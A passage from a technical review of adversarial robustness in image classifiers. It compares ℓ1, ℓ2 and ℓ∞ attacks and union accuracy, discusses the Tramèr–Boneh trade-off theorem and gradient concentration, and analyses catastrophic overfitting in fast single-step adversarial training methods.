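For the "max" network, almost every image that resists the ℓ∞ attack also resists the other two. The union accuracy, which is the share of images that resist all three attacks, is 44.0%, close to the highest possible value of 45.7%. If resistance to ℓ∞ and ℓ1 were independent among the images the network classifies correctly, only about 28% of all images would resist both.

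The last column counts only one direction of disagreement. Under SAT, 13.6% of images resist the ℓ1 attack but fall to one of the others, compared with 4.6% under the "max" strategy. The "max" network therefore has less disagreement overall, although its figure in the last column is larger. Its ℓ1 and ℓ∞ accuracies are closer together, so the disagreement is less one-sided.

Two attacks with equal success rates would break the same inputs on a two-class linear classifier, so such pairs give the clearest test. Jiang and Singh report nearly equal rates for a larger network, a Wide ResNet that they fine-tuned with RAMP. It classified 89.4% of unaltered images correctly, 55.9% under ℓ∞ attacks, 56.0% under ℓ1 attacks and 52.9% under all three. For both ℓ∞ and ℓ1, about 3% of images thus resist that attack but fall to another. Of the correctly classified images that fall to the ℓ∞ attack, at least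 nine in ten also fall to the ℓ1 attack.

### How the budgets hide disagreement between ℓ2 and ℓ∞

Images that resist the ℓ∞ attack but not the ℓ2 attack are all counted in the table's last column, so they make up at most 1.7% of images, even for the "max" network. This fits the PR1 threshold, under which the ℓ2 attack is stronger at these budgets only when the gradient is concentrated in fewer than one in twelve coordinates.

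*S2O* (2026) provides more recent results with other budgets. It adds a penalty on correlations between a network's weights to RAMP's training:

| Budgets (ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1) | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 87.1% | 73.6% | 65.3% | 59.9% | 59.9% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 74.9% | 43.4% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 37.5% |

The lowest single-norm accuracy exceeds the union accuracy by at most 0.1 points. The same holds for the three older methods in the comparison, so the small gap is not due to the new penalty. The budgets explain much of it. With ε∞ = 2/255 and ε2 = 0.5, the whole ℓ∞ ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball, so no image can be broken under ℓ∞ alone. With ε∞ = 8/255 and ε2 = 1.5, the PR1 threshold rises to 2,286, above the 1,956 of a Gaussian gradient, so the ℓ2 attack should be stronger on nearly every image.

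At ε2 = 0.5, almost no image is broken only by the ℓ2 attack, and at ε2 = 1.5, almost none is broken only by the ℓ∞ attack. Both kinds of image should be easiest to find at a budget between these two, where the attacks have equal success rates. These tables include no such budget, so they cannot show how often the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks would break different images at equal strength.

### Does the best model depend on the norm?

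Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 defended networks for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet under the usual three norms and ℓ0, which counts how many values change. To avoid relying on one budget, they measured the area under each network's curve of accuracy against budget. They divided this area by that of an ideal network that withstands, on each image, the largest perturbation that any of the real networks withstands.

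On CIFAR-10, the ranking changes drastically with the norm:

| Network trained against | Rank under ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (the best under ℓ∞) | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| ℓ2 (the best under ℓ2) | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| ℓ1 (the best under ℓ1) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| ℓ0 (the best under ℓ0) | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together (MSD) | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for two identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Calculated from the published ranks, the correlation is 0.93 between ℓ1 and ℓ2 but only 0.05 between ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Differences in training norm account for much of the low correlation between ℓ2 and ℓ∞. It rises to 0.46 among the twelve networks trained against ℓ∞, and it is 0.90 on ImageNet, where all ten networks were trained against ℓ∞. The networks also differ in size and training data, so the MSD network's low rank under ℓ∞ is not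 enough to judge training against several norms.

Scionis and colleagues do not report union accuracy, but their single-norm accuracies imply that attacks under different norms can break very different sets of images. At the benchmark budgets, the network most accurate under ℓ∞ attacks classifies 66.7% of images correctly under those attacks and 7.8% under ℓ1 attacks, so at least 58.9% of images resist the ℓ∞ attack but fall to the ℓ1 attack. The network most accurate under ℓ1 attacks classifies 51.7% correctly under those attacks and 35.7% under ℓ∞ attacks, so at least 16% resist the ℓ1 attack but fall to the ℓ∞ attack.

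A study of brain models seems to suggest the opposite. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty used image networks to predict how strongly small volumes of brain tissue, called voxels, respond to a photograph. They used a linear function to convert each network's internal features into predicted responses in regions that respond to faces, bodies or scenes. They then attacked the photographs and measured how much the predictions changed. Across all networks, people, regions and voxels, the effects of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks had a correlation of 0.97, and the order of the networks changed only slightly between the two norms.

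The budgets, 5 for ℓ2 and 3/255 for ℓ∞, give the two steps almost the same Euclidean length. If g is the gradient of a predicted response, the ratio of the ℓ∞ effect to the ℓ2 effect is, to first order,

ε∞‖g‖1/(ε2‖g‖2) = (ε∞√d/ε2)·cos θ ≈ 0.91·cos θ.

The correlation would be perfect if θ were the same everywhere, whatever its value. It can also be high when θ varies, as long as the gradient's length varies much more. The study included ordinary and adversarially trained networks, whose sensitivity to attacks differed greatly. Suppose the ℓ2 effects have a standard deviation equal to their mean and θ varies independently of them. A correlation of 0.97 then allows cos θ to have a standard deviation of about 18% of its mean. If cos θ averages 0.7, angles from about 35° to 55° would be typical.

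Predicted responses also have no decision boundary. With a classifier, two attacks may reduce the margin by nearly the same amount, but an image whose margin lies between the two amounts is misclassified under only one of them. The correlation of 0.97 therefore shows that the same models and voxels are sensitive to both attacks, but not that both attacks would break the same images.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

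Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data no classifier can resist two norms at once. Their data have two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and d + 1 features. The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀ ≥ 1/2, and −y otherwise. The d weak features are independent Gaussians with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for a constant α.

With d = 10,000 and α = 2, η is 0.02, so the sign of a single weak feature matches the class only 50.8% of the time. The sum of the weak features has a mean of 200 or −200, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the class 97.7% of the time. A classifier can therefore rely on the strong feature, the weak ones or both.

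The norm determines which choice is safe. An ℓ∞ attack with budget 2η = 0.04 hardly changes the strong feature, but it can shift every weak feature at once and move their sum by 400, from 200 to −200. An ℓ1 attack with budget 2 can change the strong feature from +1 to −1, but it can move the sum of the weak features by only 2. With p₀ = 0.95, two simple classifiers have these accuracies:

| Classifier uses | PR1 of its gradient | Unaltered | ℓ∞ attack (0.04) | ℓ1 attack (2) |
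|---|---|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 1 | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| The sum of the weak features | 10,000 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

The classifier with the concentrated gradient resists ℓ∞ attacks, and the one with the evenly spread gradient resists ℓ1 attacks. By the theorem, every classifier, linear or not, has an average error of at least one half over the two attacks, so combining the features in a cleverer way does not help.

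The proof uses two perturbations. The ℓ∞ attacker shifts every weak feature by −2yη, which gives the weak features the distribution of the opposite class and leaves the strong feature unchanged. The ℓ1 attacker flips the sign of the strong feature and leaves the weak ones unchanged. An input of class +1 after the ℓ∞ attack then has the same distribution as an input of class −1 after the ℓ1 attack, because in both the strong feature is distributed as in class +1 and the weak features as in class −1. Any answer that is right for one is therefore wrong for the other. The same holds with the classes exchanged, so the accuracies under the two attacks add up to 1. Stronger perturbations within the budgets can only lower these accuracies, so the average error is at least one half, which a classifier that always gives the same answer achieves.

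Tramèr and Boneh extend the result to other pairs of dual norms, one with p below 2 and the other with p above 2. Their proof also covers ℓ∞ and ℓ2, because changing one feature by 2 is an ℓ2 perturbation of length 2. With α = 6, for example, the sum of the weak features lies six standard deviations from zero on average, and an ℓ2 attack of length 2 moves it by two. A classifier that uses this sum therefore nearly always withstands the ℓ2 attack, but the ℓ∞ attack with budget 2η still defeats it.

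The theorem depends on the ℓ∞ budget being just large enough to reverse all the weak features, and the ℓ1 budget being just large enough to reverse the strong one. With smaller budgets, the two kinds of attacked input are no longer identical, and the proof fails. The data also contain no features of intermediate strength, which might be moderately safe under both norms. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that such distributions are much simpler than real data. They hypothesise that current models are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics with similar properties.

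### How large is the conflict on real images?

Tramèr and Boneh trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 4/255 for ℓ∞ and about 7.8 for ℓ1, and tested them on 1,000 images:

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On ℓ∞ attacks | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| On ℓ1 attacks | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Avg | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Max | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

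If resisting ℓ∞ attacks did not conflict with resisting ℓ1 attacks, one network could match both specialists, with 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ and 66.2% under ℓ1, and its union accuracy could reach 66.2%. The "max" network's union accuracy is 5.1 points lower. Its lower accuracy under ℓ1 attacks accounts for 3.7 of those points, and images it classifies correctly under ℓ1 attacks but not under ℓ∞ attacks account for the other 1.4.

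The "max" network classifies 611 of the 1,000 images correctly under both attacks and misclassifies 329 under both, including the 88 that it misclassifies without any attack. It misclassifies another 46 only under the ℓ1 attack and 14 only under the ℓ∞ attack. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the norm.

The theorem's conclusion does not hold for these images, since a union accuracy of 61.1% is far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. A milder conflict remains, because both networks trained on two norms fit the training images under both attacks, with 100% accuracy, but were less accurate on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorise training images because they do not learn features that resist attacks under both norms.

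The "max" strategy closes 90% of the gap to the ideal of 66.2% when measured from the ℓ∞-trained network, but only 61% when measured from the ℓ1-trained network. At the benchmark budgets, the ℓ∞-trained network that Croce and Hein evaluated had an accuracy of 48.1% under ℓ∞ attacks but 7.7% under ℓ1 attacks, so its union accuracy was at most 7.7%. The "max" strategy raises union accuracy to 44.0% and RAMP raises it to 44.6%, both about nine-tenths of the way to 48.1%. However, accuracy on unaltered images falls from 83.7% to 80.4% with "max" and to 81.2% with RAMP.

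On the MNIST digits, the "max" strategy did much worse. Networks trained on a single norm and tested against that norm's attack reached accuracies of 91.1% for ℓ∞, 78.5% for ℓ1 and 71.8% for ℓ2. The "max" network reached 71.7%, 62.6% and 56.0% against the same attacks, with a union accuracy of 52.4%.

Masked gradients are part of the reason, and Tramèr and Boneh traced them to the first layer of the ℓ∞-trained network. Its dominant filters respond only to pixel values above 0.3 or above 0.7, much like rounding every pixel to black or white.

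Such thresholds also lower the training loss on gradient-based ℓ2 attacks. The ℓ∞-trained network kept 78.1% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD, compared with 74.7% for the network trained on ℓ2 attacks. When gradient-free attacks were added, the ℓ∞-trained network's ℓ2 accuracy fell to 11.3%, while the ℓ2-trained network's fell only to 71.8%. Training on all three norms led to the same thresholds, because it used only gradient-based attacks, and masking the gradients lowers the loss on those attacks as much as real robustness does.

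### Attacks that mix norms

Union accuracy measures robustness to an attacker who picks one norm for each image. Tramèr and Boneh also considered an attacker who adds two perturbations, one using a fraction β of the first norm's budget and the other using 1 − β of the second's. These sums fill exactly the convex hull of the two balls, so by the hull theorem they give the attacker no advantage against a linear classifier.

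On the "max" network for CIFAR-10, mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh treat this as consistent with the linear prediction. But at least 31 of the 1,000 images were classified correctly under both separate attacks and misclassified under the mixed one. This could be due to the network's curvature, or the separate attacks could have missed adversarial examples within their own budgets.

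Mixing ℓ∞ noise with small rotations and shifts of the image did more damage, lowering accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on a CIFAR-10 network and from 83.8% to 62.6% on an MNIST network. Both networks had been trained on both kinds of attack. The hull theorem does not apply here, because a rotation moves pixel values around rather than adding a perturbation from a norm ball.

*Multiple Perturbation Attack* describes an attack that chooses a norm separately for each pixel. On one ImageNet network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, it lowered accuracy to 39.4%, while the strongest single-norm attack lowered it to 47.0%. However, each group of pixels gets the full budget of its norm, whereas Tramèr and Boneh's attacker has to divide one budget between the norms. The combined perturbation can therefore lie outside the convex hull of the three norm balls, so the larger drop in accuracy may come from a larger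 total budget rather than a better choice of norms.

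## What happens to the angle during adversarial training?

Adversarial training changes the input gradient g, so it can change the angle θ. By the gain formula, an ℓp attack with a small budget ε adds about ε‖g‖q to the loss. Training on attacked inputs therefore penalises ‖g‖1 for ℓ∞ attacks, ‖g‖2 for ℓ2 attacks and ‖g‖∞ for ℓ1 attacks. The penalty has weight ε/2 for an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs, which is the case Simon-Gabriel and colleagues analysed.

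These penalties affect small gradient entries differently. Shrinking a non-zero entry by a small amount h lowers ‖g‖1 by h, however small the entry is. It lowers ‖g‖2 by only about h|gᵢ|/‖g‖2, which is almost nothing for a small entry, and it lowers ‖g‖∞ only if the entry is the largest. To first order, ℓ∞ training should therefore remove small entries and widen θ, while ℓ1 training should shrink the largest entries and narrow it.

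A linear classifier shows the effect in its purest form. Suppose its weights w must give the input v = (4, 2, 1, 1) a score of exactly 1, and training picks the weights with the smallest penalty:

| Attack in training | Penalty | Resulting weights | PR1 | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ‖w‖1 | (0.25, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 60° |
| ℓ2 | ‖w‖2 | (0.18, 0.09, 0.05, 0.05) | 2.91 | 31.5° |
| ℓ1 | ‖w‖∞ | (0.125, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125) | 4 | 0° |

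A classifier does best against an ℓ∞ attacker by depending on a single coordinate, because the attacker can change all of them at once. An ℓ1 attacker can put its whole perturbation into one coordinate, so the best defence is to depend equally on all of them.

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, analysed how ℓ∞ training reaches such weights in networks with a single layer. With labels y of +1 and −1, each training step changes the weight wᵢ by a positive factor times

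yxᵢ − ε·sign(wᵢ).

The first term depends on how well feature i predicts the label. The second pulls the weight towards zero with force ε, however large the weight is. With ε = 0.1, a feature for which yxᵢ averages 0.3 can keep a large weight, while the weight of a feature that averages 0.02 tends to shrink towards zero. Chalasani and colleagues prove a version of this for groups of features that are independent of the rest given the label.

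### Where the angle starts

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also calculated the gradient's size at initialisation. Standard initialisation draws each weight with a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron, which keeps signal strength steady across layers. For a wide class of ReLU networks, the Euclidean length of an output's gradient then does not depend on the number of input coordinates d. If all inputs connect to the output in a similar way, a typical gradient entry has size proportional to 1/√d, so ‖g‖1, the sum of the d entries' absolute values, grows as √d.

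At a fixed ε∞, enlarging images from 32 to 256 pixels per side multiplies d by 64 and the first-order gain of an ℓ∞ attack by 8. The gain of an ℓ2 attack grows by the same factor if its budget is set to ε2 = ε∞√d.

The angle does not contribute to this growth. ‖g‖1 grows as √d and ‖g‖2 stays constant, so cos θ does not change with d, and PR1 grows in proportion to d. If the entries of g are roughly Gaussian, the angle at the start of training is near 37° at any image size.

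The theorem covers only untrained networks, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the growth persists after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to up to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a similar convolutional network at each size. The average ‖g‖1 still grew as √d. Stronger PGD training weakened this dependence on d and eventually ended it, but at that point accuracy began to fall. During training, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on test images, so θ measured on training images may not carry over to new ones.

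### Do gradients become more concentrated?

The most direct recent test is by Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel affects a network's output, and earlier studies had noticed that these maps look sparser after adversarial training. Lunk and colleagues study two-layer networks trained on an objective closely related to adversarial training. They prove that, as the data and the network grow and the budget shrinks at a suitable rate, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible average loss. If several classifiers achieve that loss, the networks approach one that minimises the average dual norm of its gradient plus a measure of its complexity. For ℓ∞ attacks, the dual norm is ‖g‖1.

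A two-dimensional example illustrates this. The labels inside a central square are random, so any boundary through the square is equally accurate. Training with ℓ∞ attacks produced boundaries parallel to the axes, where the gradient has only one non-zero entry, while training with ℓ2 attacks produced roughly diagonal boundaries.

For images, they trained two-layer networks to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10 and computed Hoyer's sparsity measure, which determines cos θ for a given d. These networks have a single output, so the loss gradient and the output gradient have the same θ.

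| Training | Hoyer's measure | Equivalent θ | Equivalent PR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.12 | 28° | 2,390 |
| On ℓ∞ attacks | 0.20 | 37° | 1,980 |
| With the objective from the theorem | 0.22 | 38° | 1,890 |

The angle widens as predicted, but only to about the angle for a Gaussian gradient. The gradient is then effectively spread over 1,980 of 3,072 coordinates, so it is not sparse in any ordinary sense.

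Hoyer's measure also rose with the ℓ∞ training budget for a ResNet-18 on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it fell slightly as the ℓ2 training budget increased. Increasing weight decay, which penalises large weights, had little effect. The change therefore seems specific to ℓ∞ attacks, as the dual-norm account predicts.

Lunk and colleagues also report the share of gradient entries below a fixed threshold, but this is weaker evidence because adversarial training shrinks the gradient as a whole. Halving every entry, for example, moves more of them below the threshold without changing θ.

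Chalasani and colleagues had already found that ℓ∞ adversarial training made explanations sparser in convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with little loss of accuracy on unaltered images. An ℓ1 penalty on the weights had nearly the same effect in logistic regression but a much smaller one in these deeper networks. Their main measure, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the input and multiplies it by the difference between the two images. A pixel that matches the baseline gets a value of zero whatever its gradient, so the sparsity of these values cannot be converted into the angle θ.

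In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, however, average ‖g‖1 was almost perfectly proportional to average ‖g‖2, and the slope was the same whether training penalised ‖g‖1, penalised ‖g‖2, used ℓ∞ attacks or used ℓ2 attacks. If ℓ∞ training widened θ much more than ℓ2 training, the slopes would differ.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. In the frog and ship networks, ℓ∞ training lowered the mean cosine by 9%, which might be hard to see in a plot of networks whose gradient norms vary widely. Inputs with large gradients also dominate an average of norms, while an average of Hoyer's measure weights every input equally. Together, the results suggest that ℓ∞ training widens the angle modestly and changes the overall size of the gradient much more.

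Evidence for the opposite prediction, that ℓ1 training spreads the gradient, is only indirect. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* reports the tightest cap on each coordinate's change that preserves 95% of an ℓ1 attack's successes. For ℓ1-APGD, the cap was 32/255 on a network trained against ℓ1 attacks and 64/255 on one trained against several norms. No cap preserved 95% of successes on networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks. This order fits the prediction, but attacks on ordinary networks also succeed under caps, probably because they don't need their full budget. The size of the margin may therefore affect the cap as much as the gradient's shape does.

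### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training takes much less computation than PGD training, but it can fail suddenly through catastrophic overfitting. The network's resistance to both FGSM and PGD improves for several epochs, or passes through the data. Then, often within one epoch, its accuracy under PGD collapses while its accuracy under FGSM stays high.

Wong, Rice and Kolter drew attention to the problem in 2020, when they revived single-step training by starting each attack at a random point in the ball. Their method, RS-FGSM, delays the collapse to larger perturbation budgets but does not always prevent it.

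Mehouachi and Jabari trained a large network, WideResNet-28-10, on CIFAR-10 images perturbed by single ℓ∞ steps with a budget of 8/255, and its accuracy under PGD collapsed. A network trained with single ℓ2 steps and a budget of 32/255 remained stable. They then trained with the general ℓp step at several fixed values of p. Training with low values was stable but gave less robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. Values of 32 and above gave more robustness at first, but it could then collapse. The best p on CIFAR-10 was about 16 to 32. Networks for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, tolerated higher values, and networks for CIFAR-100 were more sensitive to the choice of p.

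They hypothesise that the collapse occurs when the sign step is applied to a concentrated gradient. As PR1 falls, the angle θ between the gradient and its sign vector widens, which they suggest creates weaknesses that multi-step attacks can exploit. During training, they found that PR1 dropped sharply and θ widened when the collapse began. In the supplement, they describe a moderate rise before the drop and a partial recovery after it, and call for more experiments to validate the pattern.

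A drop at the moment of collapse does not show which change causes the other. A network that has just learned to defeat one particular attack will have a different gradient, whatever the reason it learned to do so. Concentrated gradients alone are not enough to cause collapse, since the ℓ∞-trained networks of Lunk and colleagues had more concentrated gradients and still resisted PGD.

### When does noise raise PR1?

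Several remedies for catastrophic overfitting add noise to the image before the attack step. Mehouachi and Jabari offer a lemma about noise added to the gradient to explain why this helps, and they have since revised the lemma. The first version stated that sufficiently weak noise never lowers the expected value of ‖g‖1/‖g‖2. This is false for a gradient without zero entries, because noise weaker than every entry changes no signs, so it leaves the expected ‖g‖1 the same but increases the expected ‖g‖2.

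The revised lemma gives a condition on the noise level M, with each entry's noise uniform between −M and M. Let κ be the average over all coordinates of (1 − |gᵢ|/M)², counting entries larger than M as zero, and let

ν = M‖g‖1/‖g‖2².

If κ is greater than ν/3, PR1 does not fall, with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−d(κ − ν/3)²/(8(sin θ + ν)²)).

κ measures how many entries are small enough for the noise to fill in, and ν reflects how much the noise lengthens the gradient. For a CIFAR-10 gradient with 30 entries of 1 and 3,042 zeros, noise with M = 0.1 gives κ = 0.99 and ν = 0.1, so PR1 is almost certain to rise. For a Gaussian gradient with many entries, κ stays below ν/3 at every M, so the lemma doesn't guarantee that PR1 will rise.

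Mehouachi and Jabari note that the lemma concerns noise in the gradient, while the training methods add noise to the image. Image noise reaches the gradient only through the network, which does not necessarily turn it into independent uniform noise. The lemma therefore shows that noise can undo concentration, but not that this is why RS-FGSM and similar methods work.

### Choosing p from the gradient

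Their own remedy uses no noise. It computes the gradient, measures its concentration, and lowers p until the training step lies close enough to the gradient. A constant β sets the share of the angle to remove, so the step should make an angle of at most (1 − β)θ with the gradient. To find p without a search, the method uses the first-order approximation based on the entropy gap ΔH:

q = 1 + (cos((1 − β)θ)/cos θ − 1)/ΔH.

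Evenly spread gradients give a q near 1 and thus a large p, which makes the step close to the sign step. The experiments used β = 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and β = 0.1 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

The table shows the reported accuracies. N-FGSM keeps the sign step but adds stronger noise than RS-FGSM and does not clip the result back into the ball. The ImageNet figures for the three older methods come from the study that introduced N-FGSM.

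| Training | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, PGD, 8/255 | ImageNet, PGD, 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0% | not reported | 0.08% |
| RS-FGSM | 35.77% | 0% | 16.49% |
| N-FGSM | 41.65% | 49.51% | 17.12% |
| Adaptive ℓp | 42.43% | 51.31% | 19.79% |

The adaptive method clearly avoids the collapse of plain FGSM. Under AutoAttack, it outperforms N-FGSM by 0.8 points, with three training runs per method and standard deviations of about half a point. The lead grows to 3.4 points at a budget of 16/255.

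The two CIFAR-10 figures for RS-FGSM must come from different networks. AutoAttack is stronger than PGD, so a network with 35.77% accuracy under AutoAttack should not drop to 0% under PGD with the same budget. Accuracy on unaltered images also differed, at 80.1% in one case and 83.6% in the other. Chance is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, because the standard deviation between runs was below 0.3 points in both cases. Some difference in the training set-up probably determined whether RS-FGSM collapsed, so the ranking of methods at this budget may depend on details unrelated to the norm.

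### The methods under common conditions

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than twenty fast training methods in one codebase. They ran each method three times, each time training the same network (a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10) for 100 epochs on the same data. They kept the version from the epoch with the highest PGD accuracy on held-out images, so a network that collapses late can still score well. This is why plain FGSM reaches 37.28% in the benchmark but 0% in the table above.

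The benchmark does not include the adaptive ℓp method, but Mehouachi and Jabari ran it in the benchmark's code with β = 0.04. The table combines both sets of results. Accuracies are under AutoAttack at 8/255, and training time is relative to FGSM on CIFAR-10.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 3.52 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 1.47 |
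| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 1.31 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 2.81 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 0.97 |
| Adaptive ℓp | 46.77% | 24.27% | 1.02 |
| RS-FGSM | 43.09% | 21.42% | 0.95 |
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 1.00 |

Changing only the attack step adds 9.5 points to plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 with almost no extra training time, and none of the three runs collapsed. But N-FGSM, which keeps the sign step, scores one point higher and is no slower. Mehouachi and Jabari's comparison ranked the two methods the other way round. On CIFAR-100, the adaptive method collapsed late in training, after the epoch whose network the benchmark kept. Mehouachi and Jabari recommend a larger β for CIFAR-100.

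They also added two techniques from the strongest fast methods to the adaptive step, a noisy starting point and a penalty that keeps the network's outputs similar before and after the attack step. This raised accuracy to 49.62% on CIFAR-10 and 26.40% on CIFAR-100. As a control, they ran the same CIFAR-10 recipe with the FGSM step. In one of three runs, PGD accuracy on held-out images fell from 47% to 16% at epoch 37. The other two runs averaged 49.34% under AutoAttack, almost the same as with the adaptive step, but their accuracy on unaltered images was about three points lower. In this recipe, the adaptive step seems to improve stability more than robustness, though the evidence for stability is a single collapsed run.

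### Is it the direction of the step or its length?

At a fixed ε, lowering p turns the step towards the gradient and also shortens it. An ℓp step has a Euclidean length of at most ε·d^(1/2 − 1/p). For a CIFAR-10 image, this maximum is 78% of the sign step's length at p = 32 and 61% at p = 16. Any benefit of a lower p could therefore come from the shorter step.

This problem is extreme in the original comparison between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training. The ℓ2 step was 32/255 ≈ 0.13 long, about one fourteenth of the sign step's 1.74. A sign step of that length would have an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6/255. Mehouachi and Jabari's own results show that FGSM training does not collapse at 2/255, where the step is three and a half times as long as the ℓ2 step. The ℓ2 run's stability is therefore what we would expect from a step this short, whatever its direction.

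FGSM training was also stable at 4/255 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but collapsed at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and at 6/255 on ImageNet. So shortening the step is enough to prevent the collapse in these cases, even though the steps still follow the gradient's signs.

The adaptive rule makes surprisingly small changes to the direction. The next table applies it to two gradients with 3,072 entries.

| Gradient | β | p | Angle with the gradient | Length relative to the sign step |
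|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.01 | 143 | 37.1° → 36.7° | 94% |
| Gaussian | 0.04 | 37 | 37.1° → 35.6° | 80% |
| 30 entries of 1, the rest 0.01 | 0.01 | 34 | 78.6° → 77.7° | 77% |
| 30 entries of 1, the rest 0.01 | 0.04 | 9 | 78.6° → 74.4° | 38% |

With β = 0.01, the setting that produced the 42.43%, the rule turns the step by less than one degree for both gradients. It also shortens the step by 23% for the concentrated gradient. In effect, the method takes shorter steps when the gradient is concentrated. This may well be useful, but not mainly because the step points closer to the gradient's direction.

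A rough calculation shows how length and angle could both matter. If the loss were linear within the ball, the sign step would be the strongest ℓ∞ attack at any θ, and a network that withstood FGSM would also withstand PGD. Catastrophic overfitting therefore requires the loss to bend inside the ball. For a step of length L along which the loss has curvature H, the curvature term ½HL² relative to the first-order gain L‖g‖2·cos θ is

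HL/(2‖g‖2·cos θ).

Doubling the step length has the same effect on this ratio as halving cos θ. A wide angle can make a single step less reliable because the step moves thousands of coordinates that add little to the first-order gain but may add to the curvature. For the concentrated gradient and β = 0.01, the adaptive rule lowers the ratio by 28% if H stays the same, and about four-fifths of that reduction comes from the shorter step.

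None of Mehouachi and Jabari's experiments holds the step length fixed. Even the control with the FGSM step changes direction and length together. Two further runs would separate them, one with ℓp steps stretched to the sign step's length and one with sign steps shortened to match the ℓp steps. If the hypothesis about the angle is right, the first run should remain stable and the second should collapse.

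### Rival explanations

When Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced GradAlign in 2020, they attributed the collapse to a loss of local linearity. The gradients at the original image and at a perturbed one start to point in different directions, so a single step no longer finds the inputs with high loss. GradAlign penalises this misalignment and keeps the sign step at its full length. In Mehouachi and Jabari's tests on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 16/255, models trained with GradAlign had 26.24% accuracy under PGD, while those trained with RS-FGSM had 0%.

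This is better causal evidence than a correlation with PR1, because the intervention acts on the proposed cause and leaves the attack step unchanged. It also shows that neither a shorter step nor a smaller p is necessary. The penalty might raise PR1 as a side effect, and recording PR1 during GradAlign training would test this. Mehouachi and Jabari treat the two accounts as compatible, because when the gradient has the same direction at both ends of an ℓ2 step, their repeated ℓ2 step converges after one iteration.

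Enforcing local linearity is slow, however. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, GradAlign took 2.8 times as long as FGSM on CIFAR-10 and 4.4 times as long on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. ELLE, a penalty with the same aim that needs less computation, averaged 32.46% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 points, which suggests that at least one run collapsed.

N-FGSM is hard to explain with any account based on the step alone. Its step still follows the signs, and its training perturbations can be longer than those of FGSM because its noise covers a wider range than the budget and it does not clip the result. Yet it did not collapse at any budget up to 16/255 in Mehouachi and Jabari's CIFAR-10 tests, so the total distance from the original image cannot be the trigger for collapse. A defender of the angle hypothesis could reply that the noise spreads the gradient,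 but showing this would require measuring PR1 on noisy images, which the lemma does not cover.

Other accounts concern what the network learns from the attacked images. An attacker computes the FGSM step from the correct label, so the perturbation carries information about that label. A network could learn to recognise this pattern instead of resisting it, and would then do well under FGSM but badly under PGD, whose perturbations look different. Lin and colleagues (2024) similarly describe catastrophic overfitting as dependence on "pseudo-robust" shortcuts. LIET (Pan and colleagues, 2025) removes label information during training and has the highest accuracy of the single-step methods on CIFAR-100 in the benchmark. This result is consistent with the account but doesn't confirm it, because LIET also uses a special starting point and a penalty on changes in the network's output, and these could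 also contribute to its accuracy.

The label-information account could also explain why the sign step is especially prone to collapse. A sign step writes its pattern into every pixel value at full strength, including those that barely affect the loss. Noise obscures this pattern, and a lower p weakens it most where the gradient is small. Adding noise and lowering p would then both work even if the angle between the gradient and its signs did not contribute to the collapse.
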